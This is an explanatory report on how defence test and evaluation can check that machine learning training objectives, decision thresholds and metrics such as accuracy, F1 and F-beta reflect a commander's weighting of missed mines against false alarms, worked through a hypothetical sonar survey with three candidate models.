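# Aligning machine learning training objectives with mission priorities in defence test and evaluation

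## Training objectives, metrics and the people involved in defence testing

A training objective is the numerical quantity that a machine learning algorithm adjusts a model to improve. In defence programmes, an engineer at a contractor usually chooses this quantity, long before any commander relies on the result. Aligning the objective with mission priorities means ensuring that when a model improves by the engineer's measure, it also improves by the commander's. An objective mismatch is a difference between what the training objective or metric rewards and what the mission needs, large enough to change which model is best.

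Test and evaluation, the part of military procurement that measures whether a system works before forces depend on it, is largely responsible for finding such a mismatch. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Those the auditors examined included automatic target recognition. The main official text on testing such systems, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), includes instructions for testers on checking the objective.

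### How a supervised model learns

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that people have already labelled with the right answer. For example, an underwater vehicle tows a sonar over the seabed, and each object that stands out in the recording is called a contact. A few contacts are mines, and the rest are rocks, lost anchors and oil drums. To make a training set, analysts go through old recordings and label every contact "mine" or "not a mine".

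The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of them. The function gives each contact a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score is meant to indicate that the contact is more likely to be a mine. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and the scores are meaningless. In each round of training, the algorithm runs a batch of labelled contacts through the model, compares each score with its label, computes a penalty for the difference, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. After many rounds, the penalty stops falling and training ends.

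The formula for the penalty is the loss function, which is simply a training objective that the algorithm minimises. For *n* labelled contacts it has the general form

L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(sᵢ, yᵢ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, sᵢ is the score that the model gives contact *i*, yᵢ is the label (1 for a mine, 0 for anything else), and ℓ is the penalty for one contact. The developer picks ℓ. One simple choice is the squared difference between score and label. A mine with a score of 0.3 then adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the sum, and a rock with a score of 0.7 adds (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 as well. Under this loss the two errors weigh exactly the same, although the first may leave a live mine in a shipping lane and the second sends a diver down to look at a rock. The labels do not correct this, because they record what each object was and carry no information about what an error would cost.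 The objective function is, in the words of the Department of Defense guidebook, "the only guidance the learning algorithm has" about which outputs are desirable.

A model with so many parameters can also fit the quirks of its training examples and then do poorly on new data, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes the standard arrangement. The algorithm adjusts the parameters on training data, the developer compares versions on validation data (typically 10 to 20 per cent of the training data), and a separate evaluator measures the finished model on test data that the developer has not seen. For operational testing, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) also distinguishes a test set,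 which developers and testers share, from an independent test set, which testers withhold from the developer and which has no examples in common with the other sets.

Testing a model on data withheld from training protects against memorisation, but not against a badly chosen score, which measures the wrong thing on new data too.

### Loss, metric and threshold

Engineers usually train dozens of candidate models, varying the model's structure, the algorithm's settings and when training stops. To choose one, they compute a performance metric, a score for judging or selecting a trained model, on the validation data. The metric may be the loss itself, but it does not have to be. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, notes that the statistics developers follow during training may relate directly to the objective function or may measure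 something independent of it.

Engineers commonly train models on a smooth loss, then choose between them using a measure closer to what they care about, such as the number of mines found. They use two quantities because the training algorithm needs a loss that responds to very small changes in the parameters, since that response shows which way to shift them. A count of missed mines does not respond in this way. If a small adjustment raises a mine's score from 0.20 to 0.21, the score is still below any reasonable cut-off and the count does not change.

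Someone must also set a decision threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as a detection. A contact that scores 0.35 goes unreported at a threshold of 0.5 but appears on the operator's screen at 0.3, even though the model hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold can only add contacts to the list, so the operator sees more of the mines and usually more of the rocks too.

In an ordinary classifier, the training algorithm computes the penalty from the score and the decision threshold comes afterwards, so the threshold is not part of the objective function. The Department of Defense guidebook words this loosely when it suggests "adjusting the objective function's decision threshold used during training" to trade precision against recall. A tester who asks a contractor only for the objective function may never learn what the threshold is or why it was chosen.

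Different people can choose the loss, the metric and the threshold, sometimes months apart. An engineer chooses the loss before training, a team lead may choose the metric when the candidate models are ready to compare, and the threshold may not be set until the system is in the field. A later choice can undo a good earlier one. For example, an engineer who is told that missed mines matter most may use a loss that penalises misses heavily. If the team then keeps the model with the fewest total errors, and the installer leaves the threshold at its factory setting, the delivered system may give little priority to avoiding missed mines.

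### Counting errors and reading scores

Once a threshold is in place, every contact falls under one of four headings. Testers of sensors and machine learning engineers use different names for them:

- hit (true positive): the contact is a mine and the model reports it;
- miss (false negative): the contact is a mine and the model does not report it;
- false alarm (false positive): the contact is something else and the model reports it as a mine;
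- correct rejection (true negative): the contact is something else and the model does not report it.

Two ratios summarise these counts. Recall, which sensor engineers call the probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the model reports, or hits ÷ (hits + misses). Precision is the share of the model's reports that are real targets, or hits ÷ (hits + false alarms). The F1 score, a common default in machine learning, combines the two into one number.

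Neither precision nor recall counts correct rejections. This is often convenient for a mine survey, where there is no need to give credit for each of several thousand rocks correctly left alone. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions that both metrics can be misleading when correct rejections matter to the mission.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of mines and 1 per cent of other contacts. Among 10,000 contacts that include 100 mines, it makes 90 hits and 99 false alarms, a precision of 0.48. If only 10 of the 10,000 contacts are mines, the same model at the same threshold makes 9 hits and about 100 false alarms, and its precision drops to 0.08. Recall is 0.90 in both cases. Testers therefore need to adjust precision measured on a range full of practice mines before using it to forecast performance in a real strait.

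Calibration is the agreement between a model's scores, read as probabilities before any threshold is applied, and observed frequencies. Of 200 contacts that a well calibrated model scores at 0.3, about 60 are mines. A model can rank contacts well without being well calibrated. Halving every score from a well calibrated model leaves the contacts in the same order, and halving the threshold as well gives the same detections, so precision and recall do not change. But the contacts that now score 0.3 are mines about 60 per cent of the time, so a commander who read the score as a probability would underestimate the danger by half.

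### Who does what

Brown and colleagues divide the work among a developer, an evaluator and an operator. The developer is often a defence contractor but can be a government laboratory, and in some programmes several groups compete. Developers want a model that works in the field, but Brown and colleagues describe them as "very strongly motivated by the need to meet the evaluation criteria" that the evaluator sets. The evaluator therefore influences the design through the choice of criteria.

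In the United States, the office of the programme manager, the official responsible for a system's cost, schedule and performance, does much of that writing. Unlike testers and operators, the programme manager can direct the contractor through the contract. The programme office also draws up the test and evaluation master plan, which contains the required performance levels, the evaluation criteria and the decision points. The plan is the programme manager's main tool for managing all test activities, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the programme executive officers, who are above the programme office in the chain.

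*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes the two traditional stages of testing in the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Developmental testers work alongside the design effort, checking components and whole systems against technical specifications and the contract, and report to the programme manager and the designers. Operational testers work independently and assess whether representative users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. If the contract for a machine learning model names an unsuitable metric, the model can meet the contract, pass developmental testing and show its weakness only when users operate it. Changing the loss function at that point requires retraining and a second round of tests. The report concludes more broadly that a clear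 division between the two stages, which served aircraft well for 70 years, does not work for AI because the models need continual retraining and re-evaluation.

The Pentagon's independent operational test office has also shrunk. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by that September. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly for routine reasons such as completed tests and cancelled programmes. The auditors warned of undocumented shortfalls in fielded weapons but reported no confirmed case. With fewer people overseeing the final stage of testing, it matters more that developmental testers and programme managers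 catch a mismatch early.

Operators use the system. They include the sonar analyst who reads the list of detections and the diver or drone crew who investigates them. They see errors first, and some systems let them adjust the detection threshold. The commander is responsible for the mission and knows whether a convoy is waiting, how many dives the team can manage in a day and how much risk to a ship is tolerable. The commander is therefore best placed to judge how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, but seldom deals directly with the loss function. The commander's judgement has to pass through requirements, a contract and a specification before an engineer acts on it, and it may never reach the engineer.

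Testers may not notice when a training objective fails to reflect mission priorities. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) described why in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. Machine learning engineers try to maximise performance on representative data, whereas test engineers try to establish that the system behaves as expected and meets its users' requirements. Despite these different aims, the two groups used similar or identical metrics, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of no established metrics for the application as opposed to the learning. Their account reviews practice as of 2023 and is not based on a count of programmes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, later cautioned that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A tester who reuses the developer's metric can independently check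 the developer's result, but cannot learn from it whether the metric measures the right quantity.

### A mine survey with three models

Navies already buy such systems. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 the US Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that trains and monitors mine-detection models for underwater drones. The drones' sensors include side-scan sonar. Domino claims to have cut the time needed to update a model from as much as six months to days. If so, engineers will either choose the loss, metric and threshold far more often or reuse the old ones without reviewing them.

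In this hypothetical example, a sonar survey of a shipping lane yields 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are mines. Three candidate models, each with its threshold already set, process the same contacts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 70 | 98 | 56 |
| Misses | 30 | 2 | 44 |
| False alarms | 30 | 82 | 4 |
| Correct rejections | 9,870 | 9,818 | 9,896 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
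| Recall | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

A contractor can deliver any of three models for detecting mines in a lane. Model A gives divers 100 contacts to investigate and misses 30 mines. Model B gives them 180 contacts, nearly half of them harmless, and misses 2 mines. Model C gives them only 60 contacts, almost all of them mines, but misses 44. Which model is best, and who should decide?

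## Turning a commander's priorities into numbers

Which of the three mine-detection models is best depends not only on the sonar data but also on how much worse the commander judges it to leave a mine in the lane than to send divers down to a rock. The cost ratio expresses this judgement as the harm of one missed target divided by the harm of one false alarm. Programme documents often describe what commanders want in detail but seldom include this number, so testers usually have to ask for it.

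### Priorities in programme documents

The best place to start is the concept of employment, which describes how, where and by whom a force will use a system. For the mine survey, it might state that drones survey the lane overnight, an analyst reviews the detections in the morning, and divers check each one before ships enter. A tester can use this to work out the consequences of each kind of error. If ships enter as soon as the divers finish, a missed mine may sink one of them. If the lane is searched again before ships enter, a miss is much less serious.

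Operational testers organise their work around critical operational issues, which are questions about whether a unit can do its job with the system, such as whether it can clear the lane before a convoy arrives. They answer these questions with measures of effectiveness, such as the hours needed to open the lane or the number of mines left in it. Requirements documents add thresholds, which set the minimum acceptable performance, and often a more ambitious objective value. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024) gives procedures for preparing operational testers' contribution to the test and evaluation master plan.

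Thresholds set minimum scores without showing how to trade one measure against another. If a requirement is at least 0.70 for both precision and recall, only Model A passes. If it is a recall of at least 0.90, only Model B passes, and if it is a precision of at least 0.90, only Model C passes. Each threshold is a separate pass-or-fail test with no credit for exceeding it, so a tester cannot tell whether the requirement's author would have given up some precision for more recall.

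The trade-off is probably missing for several reasons. People often write requirements before anyone knows which combinations are achievable, when nothing discourages them from asking for high values of both. A list of separate requirements also has no obvious place to state how much of one quantity to give up for another. And people are uncomfortable assigning a number to the harm of a miss. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) could express the harm of a false positive as wasted analyst time, but argued that any particular value for the harm of a false negative is difficult to defend.

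Some requirement writers avoid the problem by asking for a system that "detects targets as well as humans". The Department of Defense guidebook calls such requirements ambiguous because they could mean the best human or the average one, and typical or worst-case performance. They also don't specify which errors matter, so a model could match a human's total number of errors while missing far more targets. The guidebook advises asking warfighters about the relative importance of precision and recall, which suggests that the documents don't state it.

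### What replaced JCIDS

Until 2025, US requirements for major systems went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), in which a council of senior officers validated documents drafted by the armed services. *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had decided in a memo of 20 August to end the process. A version of the memo with the same title, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November.

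Under the November memo, the council stops, as far as the law permits, validating the services' documents, and each service determines its own requirements. The council instead ranks the joint force's "Key Operational Problems" every year. A new board recommends funding for work on the highest-ranked problems, and a new engineering activity runs experiments on them with industry. The replacement process took effect on 15 January 2026, according to a military briefing, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*.

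The annual ranking compares problems with one another, so it might place sea mines above some other threat, but it would not specify how many false alarms an engineer should accept to avoid missing one mine. The November memo contains no instruction to state that trade-off. It does include a request for the services to review their own processes, partly to give acquisition officials more flexibility to trade performance for speed or lower cost. A programme manager who accepts lower recall to field a detector sooner is making the commander's trade-off, whether or not the commander has expressed it as a number.

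The Department of Defense guidebook predates these changes and still refers to JCIDS documents. Its advice to consult warfighters doesn't depend on them.

### Three usable forms of a priority

A commander can express a priority as a ratio, a hard limit or a ranking. A ratio of 50, for example, means that one missed mine is as bad as 50 false alarms. The ratio is the most informative of the three because it can be used to score every combination of misses and false alarms.

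A hard limit is a minimum or maximum that a model must meet however well it performs on other measures, such as "recall of at least 0.95" or "no more than 100 contacts a day for the divers". Hard limits suit cases where harm jumps at a certain point, for example when the dive team runs out of daylight. They can also rule out a model that finds more mines. With a limit of 100 contacts, Model B fails because it reports 180, while Model A just passes but leaves 28 more mines in the lane. Before accepting the limit, the commander should see that difference and consider adding a second dive team instead. Engineers might also bring Model B within the limit by raising its decision threshold, but they would have to measure how many mines it then misses.

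A ranking puts classes of target or situations in order without saying how far apart they are. For example, a commander may say that missing a modern seabed mine is worse than missing a moored mine, which is worse than missing a decades-old drifting one. This is easy to obtain but incomplete, because training and model selection both need quantities. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, offered a way to fill the gap with weights computed from the ranks alone. With *n* classes, the class ranked *k* receives

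wₖ = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

For three classes the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so a missed seabed mine counts 5.5 times as much as a missed drifting mine. That factor comes from the formula, so a tester who uses it should ask the commander to approve it.

### Asking for the cost ratio

Suppose a tester interviews the commander of the mine-clearance unit. The tester first specifies that a convoy enters the lane as soon as the divers finish, that there is no second search, and that each false alarm takes a dive team one hour. Without these details, two commanders may answer with different situations in mind.

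The tester then offers a choice between two survey results. One leaves a single mine undetected and produces no false alarms. The other finds every mine but sends the divers to ten harmless objects. The commander prefers the ten wasted dives. The tester raises the number to 200, and the commander refuses because the convoy would miss its date. The commander accepts 40, refuses 80, and finds it hard to choose at about 50. This indifference point gives a cost ratio of about 50 false alarms to one missed mine. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976), a standard text of decision analysis, sets out the underlying method, which defines a trade-off by pairs of outcomes between which a person is indifferent.

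One answer is not enough, so the tester can reverse the question and ask for a number: "How many false alarms would you accept to avoid one missed mine?" The tester can also change the scale and ask how many missed mines the commander would accept to avoid 500 false alarms. A commander with a constant ratio of 50 would say ten. If the answer is one or two, the ratio is not constant, and a single number will misrepresent the commander's view of large surveys. Finally, the tester shows the commander which model the ratio selects and how many dives and missed mines to expect from it. A commander who finds these results unacceptable should revise the ratio.

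Indifference questions become cumbersome when there are more than two things to trade. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1986) describe an alternative, swing weighting, in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*. Suppose the candidate models also differ in how long they take to deliver a list of detections:

1. The tester writes down the worst and best values among the candidates. Misses run from 44 to 2, false alarms from 82 to 4, and delivery time from 30 hours to 6.
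2. The commander imagines a system with the worst value on all three and picks the one to improve first, from worst to best. The commander picks misses, and this swing gets 100 points.
3. The commander scores the other swings against it, giving 20 points to delivery time and 4 to false alarms.
4. The tester divides each score by the size of its swing. Misses get 100 ÷ 42 = 2.38 points per mine, false alarms 4 ÷ 78 = 0.051 points each, and delivery time 20 ÷ 24 = 0.83 points per hour.

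The cost ratio is 2.38 ÷ 0.051, or about 46, close to the 50 from the indifference questions. An hour's delay is as bad as about 16 false alarms. The ratio is imprecise because the score for false alarms is so small. If the commander had given them 3 points instead of 4, the ratio would be 62, and with 5 points it would be 37. For lopsided trade-offs like this one, indifference questions are the better tool, and swing weighting can serve as a check.

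The swings matter because people cannot sensibly say how important something is without knowing how much of it is at stake. Suppose every candidate missed between 2 and 4 mines, while false alarms still ran from 4 to 82. A commander who considers one missed mine as bad as 50 false alarms should then give misses 100 points and false alarms 78, although a mine is no less dangerous than before. Edwards and Barron acknowledged that an earlier version of their own method asked only about importance and ignored the swings. A questionnaire that asks commanders to rate "avoiding missed mines" and "avoiding false alarms" from 1 to 10 has the same flaw.

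### Comparing the three models

With a cost ratio *R*, the total cost of a model, measured in false alarms, is

total cost = R × misses + false alarms

Correct rejections carry no penalty, and neither do hits, since the divers have to deal with real mines in any case. The table applies the formula to the survey of 10,000 contacts at two ratios. A ratio of 50 fits a final clearance before a convoy sails. A ratio of 1 might fit a quick survey before a full search, which will probably find any missed mines.

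| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30 | 2 | 44 |
| False alarms | 30 | 82 | 4 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 50 | 1,530 | 182 | 2,204 |
| Total cost at a ratio of 1 | 60 | 84 | 48 |

At a ratio of 50, Model B has by far the lowest total penalty and Model C the highest. At a ratio of 1, the order reverses. A contractor who delivers Model C could therefore serve the quick survey well and the convoy very badly. Model A does not have the lowest penalty in either case, although it is the only model that meets the requirement of 0.70 for both precision and recall.

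The number of mines affects total cost as well as precision. Suppose a commander gives a ratio of 10. In the survey above, with 100 mines, the total cost is 102 for Model B and 444 for Model C. If a lane has only 10 mines among its 10,000 contacts and the models' error rates stay the same, the total cost is about 85 for Model B and 48 for Model C. Model B's extra false alarms now outweigh the missed mines it avoids. Testers should therefore calculate total cost using the numbers of mines and other contacts they expect in the mission.

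### Why the cost of a false alarm varies

The formula treats the hundredth false alarm as no worse than the first. This is reasonable if the divers have time to spare, but if they don't, each false alarm they investigate takes time they could have spent on a real mine further down the list. Ish and colleagues modelled this effect mathematically for intelligence analysts who can review only part of a system's output, and found that the better of two systems can depend on how much the analysts can review. The same is true in the mine survey. The next table shows how many mines the divers find if they take contacts from the list in no particular order and stop when their time or the list runs out.

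| Contacts the divers can check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 33 | 56 |
| 100 | 70 | 54 | 56 |
| 180 | 70 | 98 | 56 |

Each model is best at one level of capacity. Sorting the list by score would help Model B if its scores rank contacts well. Ish and colleagues found that, in their own model, the best threshold usually marks exactly as many items as the analysts can review. They also avoided assigning a value to a missed item by showing decision makers how the share of useful items found rises with the time spent. This presents the choice well but does not remove the trade-off. A commander who picks Model B over Model A accepts 52 more false alarms to avoid 28 misses, which treats a miss as at least 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

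False alarms can also change how people respond to the next alarm. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were genuine. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, so those with less reliable alarms ignored more of them, including real ones. The rest tended to respond to all the alarms or none.

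If mine-clearance teams behaved like those students, they would investigate 54 per cent of Model B's contacts and find about 53 mines, compared with 93 per cent and about 52 mines for Model C, so almost all of Model B's advantage would disappear.

Trained crews with orders to check every contact may well behave differently. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts of possible collisions issued to working air traffic controllers. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored genuine alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they could see the aircraft for themselves. A sonar analyst usually has no independent view of the seabed, so neither study transfers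 directly, and testers need to measure the effect with the system's own operators.

Programme offices may also hope that operators will correct the model's errors. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) observed in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that many designs assume this, that testers do not currently check the assumption effectively, and that designers often overlook the chance of a human overruling a correct output. Suppose an analyst reviews Model B's list and removes half of the false alarms, but also dismisses one real mine in ten. False alarms fall from 82 to 41, while misses rise from 2 to about 12. If one miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, the review makes the overall result worse, raising the weighted error total from 182 to about 630.

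The Department of Defense guidebook describes tendencies to trust automation too much and too little, which vary between people and in the same person over time. These tendencies are slow to measure. A model can process thousands of test contacts in minutes, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that testers can get tens of human participants at best for most systems. Estimates of how operators change the consequences of errors will therefore be much rougher than estimates of the model's error rates.

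### Objections to using numbers

One commander may give a tester a ratio of 20 and another a ratio of 200. A range is often enough to choose a model. Model B is the best of the three at any ratio above about 1.9, so both commanders would choose it despite their tenfold disagreement. A range does not help if it includes the point where the best model changes. Commanders who give ratios of 1 and 5 need different models, and averaging their answers to 3 would give both of them the second commander's model. Someone with authority over both missions then has to decide, or the programme has to supply two settings.

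Priorities also shift between the phases of a mission. A unit that wants few false alarms during a quick survey wants very few misses on the day the convoy sails. Ish and colleagues recommend re-evaluating a system regularly and retuning it as users' priorities change, and CNAS advises programme offices to keep revising metrics with testers and operators as mission concepts evolve. A system could have separate settings for survey and clearance, each with its own weighting of misses against false alarms. But testers would then have to test both settings, and someone would have to remember to switch. Leaving the survey setting on during clearance would cause the misses that the commander wanted to avoid. If the settings differ only in their threshold, a model trained for one phase may also not perform well in the other.

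Psychologists have shown that people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, presented people with two road-safety programmes. One would cost $55 million a year and leave 500 casualties, and the other would cost $12 million and leave 570. When participants saw all four figures and chose between the programmes, 67 per cent preferred the one with fewer casualties. Other participants saw three of the figures and filled in the fourth to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

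This matters for the mine survey because a commander asked "How many false alarms would you accept?" also has to supply a missing number. Commanders may give a lower ratio in reply than their choices between two survey results imply. Using both methods and recording the answers as a range shows the difference, but not which answer is right, and the commander may have had no settled ratio before the interview. Reporting "between 20 and 80, from two methods" is more honest than reporting 50.

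A more fundamental objection is that no ratio should trade civilian harm against other errors. If a model picks out hostile boats among fishing vessels, a false alarm could lead to an attack on a fishing crew. Many commanders would find a ratio between the crew's deaths and missed hostile boats repugnant. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks directed at civilians. It also prohibits attacks in which the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it gives no numerical rate for that comparison. US policy on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

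The usual reply is to take such harm out of the cost ratio and set a hard limit on it. Engineers then look for the model that misses the fewest threats while staying within the limit. This answers the objection better than a ratio does, but only partly. Only a model that never reports a hostile boat can meet a limit of zero, and any other limit accepts some errors. Testing cannot confirm a rate of zero either. If testers see no false identifications of fishing boats in 300 independent trials, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. Strict limits can also conflict when a miss endangers civilians too, as when a mine remains under a ferry route. A commander who limits both kinds of error may find that no available model meets both limits, and must then relax one, restrict where the force uses the system, or decide not to use it.

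## What accuracy and the F1 score assume about errors

Any metric that combines misses and false alarms into one score weights one against the other. Its implied cost ratio is the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the gain in score from finding one more mine. A tester can compare this number directly with the commander's cost ratio. If the commander's ratio is 50 and the metric's is 2, engineers who select models by that metric may accept far too many missed mines.

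### Accuracy when targets are rare

Accuracy is the share of all contacts that a model classifies correctly as mines or harmless objects. In the survey of 10,000 contacts, Model C has the highest accuracy at 99.52 per cent, followed by Model A at 99.40 and Model B at 99.16. A program that never reports a mine is right about all 9,900 harmless contacts and scores 99.00 per cent. This is 0.16 percentage points below Model B, which finds 98 of the 100 mines.

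In a more extreme case from the Department of Defense guidebook, a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. The problem also arises when analysts match records of the same person across two databases, because nearly all possible pairs of records belong to different people. Hand and Christen point out in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms* that a program can easily reach 99.99 per cent accuracy on large databases by rejecting every pair.

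When targets are rare, all the accuracy scores are close to 100 per cent, but the more serious problem is that accuracy counts every error once. Its implied cost ratio is therefore always 1, which treats a missed mine as no worse than a wasted dive. In a lane with only 10 mines among 10,000 contacts, the program that never reports anything makes 10 errors, compared with about 33 for Model A and 83 for Model B, so it has the highest accuracy. This ranking would be correct for a commander who weighted the two errors equally, since 83 wasted dives would outweigh finding 10 mines, but few commanders clearing a lane for a convoy would weight them that way.

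### Three models with the same F1 score

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids the most obvious failure of accuracy. It comes from research on document search. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to a 1979 textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen and to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, after which it spread to computer vision, medicine and other fields. In terms of hits (TP), false alarms (FP) and misses (FN), the formula is

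F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A program that never reports a mine has no hits and scores 0. The three candidate models score:

- Model A: 140 / (140 + 30 + 30) = 0.70
- Model B: 196 / (196 + 82 + 2) = 0.70
- Model C: 112 / (112 + 4 + 44) = 0.70

A team that selects models by F1 would therefore have no reason to choose the model that leaves 2 mines in the lane over Model C, which leaves 44. If Model C found one more mine, its score would rise to 0.71 and the team would select it.

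The tie in F1 score depends on the choice of average. The Fowlkes-Mallows index, the geometric mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 for Model B, 0.72 for Model C and 0.70 for Model A. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, both scores treat precision and recall as equally important, but on most missions decision makers have a preference between models with the same score, because they find some levels of precision or recall unacceptable.

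### The cost ratio implied by F1

Finding one more mine improves the F1 score by more than avoiding one false alarm does, because it removes a miss and also adds a hit. F1 therefore implies that a miss is worse than a false alarm, even though the two have the same weight in the formula.

To find the exact ratio, let P be the number of real targets, so that FN = P − TP. The formula becomes

F = 2TP / (TP + FP + P)

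which rearranges to

(2 − F) × TP = F × FP + F × P

Now keep F and P fixed. One more hit adds 2 − F to the left side. To restore the balance, the number of false alarms must rise by

implied cost ratio = (2 − F) / F

At a score of 0.70 the ratio is 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86. This matches the survey, where Model B makes 28 more hits than Model A and 52 more false alarms, and 52 ÷ 28 is also 1.86.

In *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) proved that the classifier with the highest F1 in any set also minimises the weighted total of misses and false alarms, where each miss has weight 1 − F/2, each false alarm has weight F/2, and F is that highest F1. The ratio of the miss weight to the false-alarm weight is again (2 − F)/F. As they point out, developers do not know these weights in advance, because the weights depend on the best classifier's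 F1.

An engineer who adopts F1 also adopts a weighting of hits against false alarms that nobody chose and that changes as the model improves. When a project's early models score 0.50, one extra hit is worth three false alarms. When later models score 0.90, it is worth only 1.22, although the mines are just as dangerous. The weighting would match a commander's ratio of 50 to 1 only if the model's F1 were about 0.04, which is too poor for any contractor to deliver.

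### The threshold that maximises F1

Developers often set the decision threshold at the value that maximizes F1 on validation data. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for a calibrated model, this threshold equals half the best F1 the model can achieve.

The implied cost ratio gives the same threshold. Suppose a contact has probability p of being a mine and the cost ratio is R. Leaving it off the list has an expected cost of p × R and reporting it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so reporting is better when p is above 1/(1 + R). Substituting (2 − F)/F for R gives a threshold of F/2.

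| Best F1 | Implied cost ratio | Threshold that maximises F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 5.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.45 |

A commander with a ratio of 50 would want divers to check every contact with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being a mine. If the developer maximises F1 and reaches 0.70, the operator sees only contacts with more than a 35 per cent chance, and so never sees one with a 20 per cent chance.

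When costs are fixed, the threshold depends only on them, but under F1 it also depends on the other contacts in the same batch. Lipton and colleagues show this with an example that also applies to sonar. A contact with a 10 per cent chance of being a mine belongs on the list if every other contact is less likely to be one. If it arrives in a large batch where all the others have a 50 per cent chance, the best possible F1 is about 0.67, which raises the threshold to about 0.33, so the contact is left off.

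Lipton and colleagues proved that when a model has learned nothing and gives every contact the same score, reporting every contact maximises expected F1. In a case study, they assigned subject labels to biomedical articles and maximised F1 averaged over the labels. Several rare labels, including "Platypus", were assigned to more than a third of the test documents.

Tuning a threshold for F1 on a small validation set can also lead to the wrong choice. Lipton and colleagues analysed a model whose scores were pure noise. The best policy for F1 is again to report every contact, but if the highest-scoring contact happens to be a real target, reporting only that contact can look better on the validation data. By their formula, avoiding this error takes about 10,000 contacts when 1 in 100 is a target, and about a million when 1 in 1,000 is. A useful model should be less vulnerable, but a tester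 who learns that a contractor tuned the threshold for F1 on a few hundred contacts should ask to see the results at neighbouring thresholds.

### Weighting recall with F-beta

The F-beta score has a parameter, β, for giving recall more weight than precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Christen and colleagues describe β in the F-beta score as how many times more important recall is to the user than precision. F1 is F-beta with β set to 1. A 2016 survey they quote found that most articles using F-beta on data with rare targets left β at 1.

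The same derivation gives Fβ an implied cost ratio of (1 + β² − F)/F, which also follows from the costs that Puthiya Parambath and colleagues derived. Model B has an F2 score of 490 ÷ 580, or 0.845, so its implied ratio is (5 − 0.845) ÷ 0.845, or about 4.9. A developer who reports using F2 "because recall matters twice as much" has set a cost ratio of nearly 5, about a tenth of the commander's 50. For Model B, a ratio of 50 would require a β of about 7.

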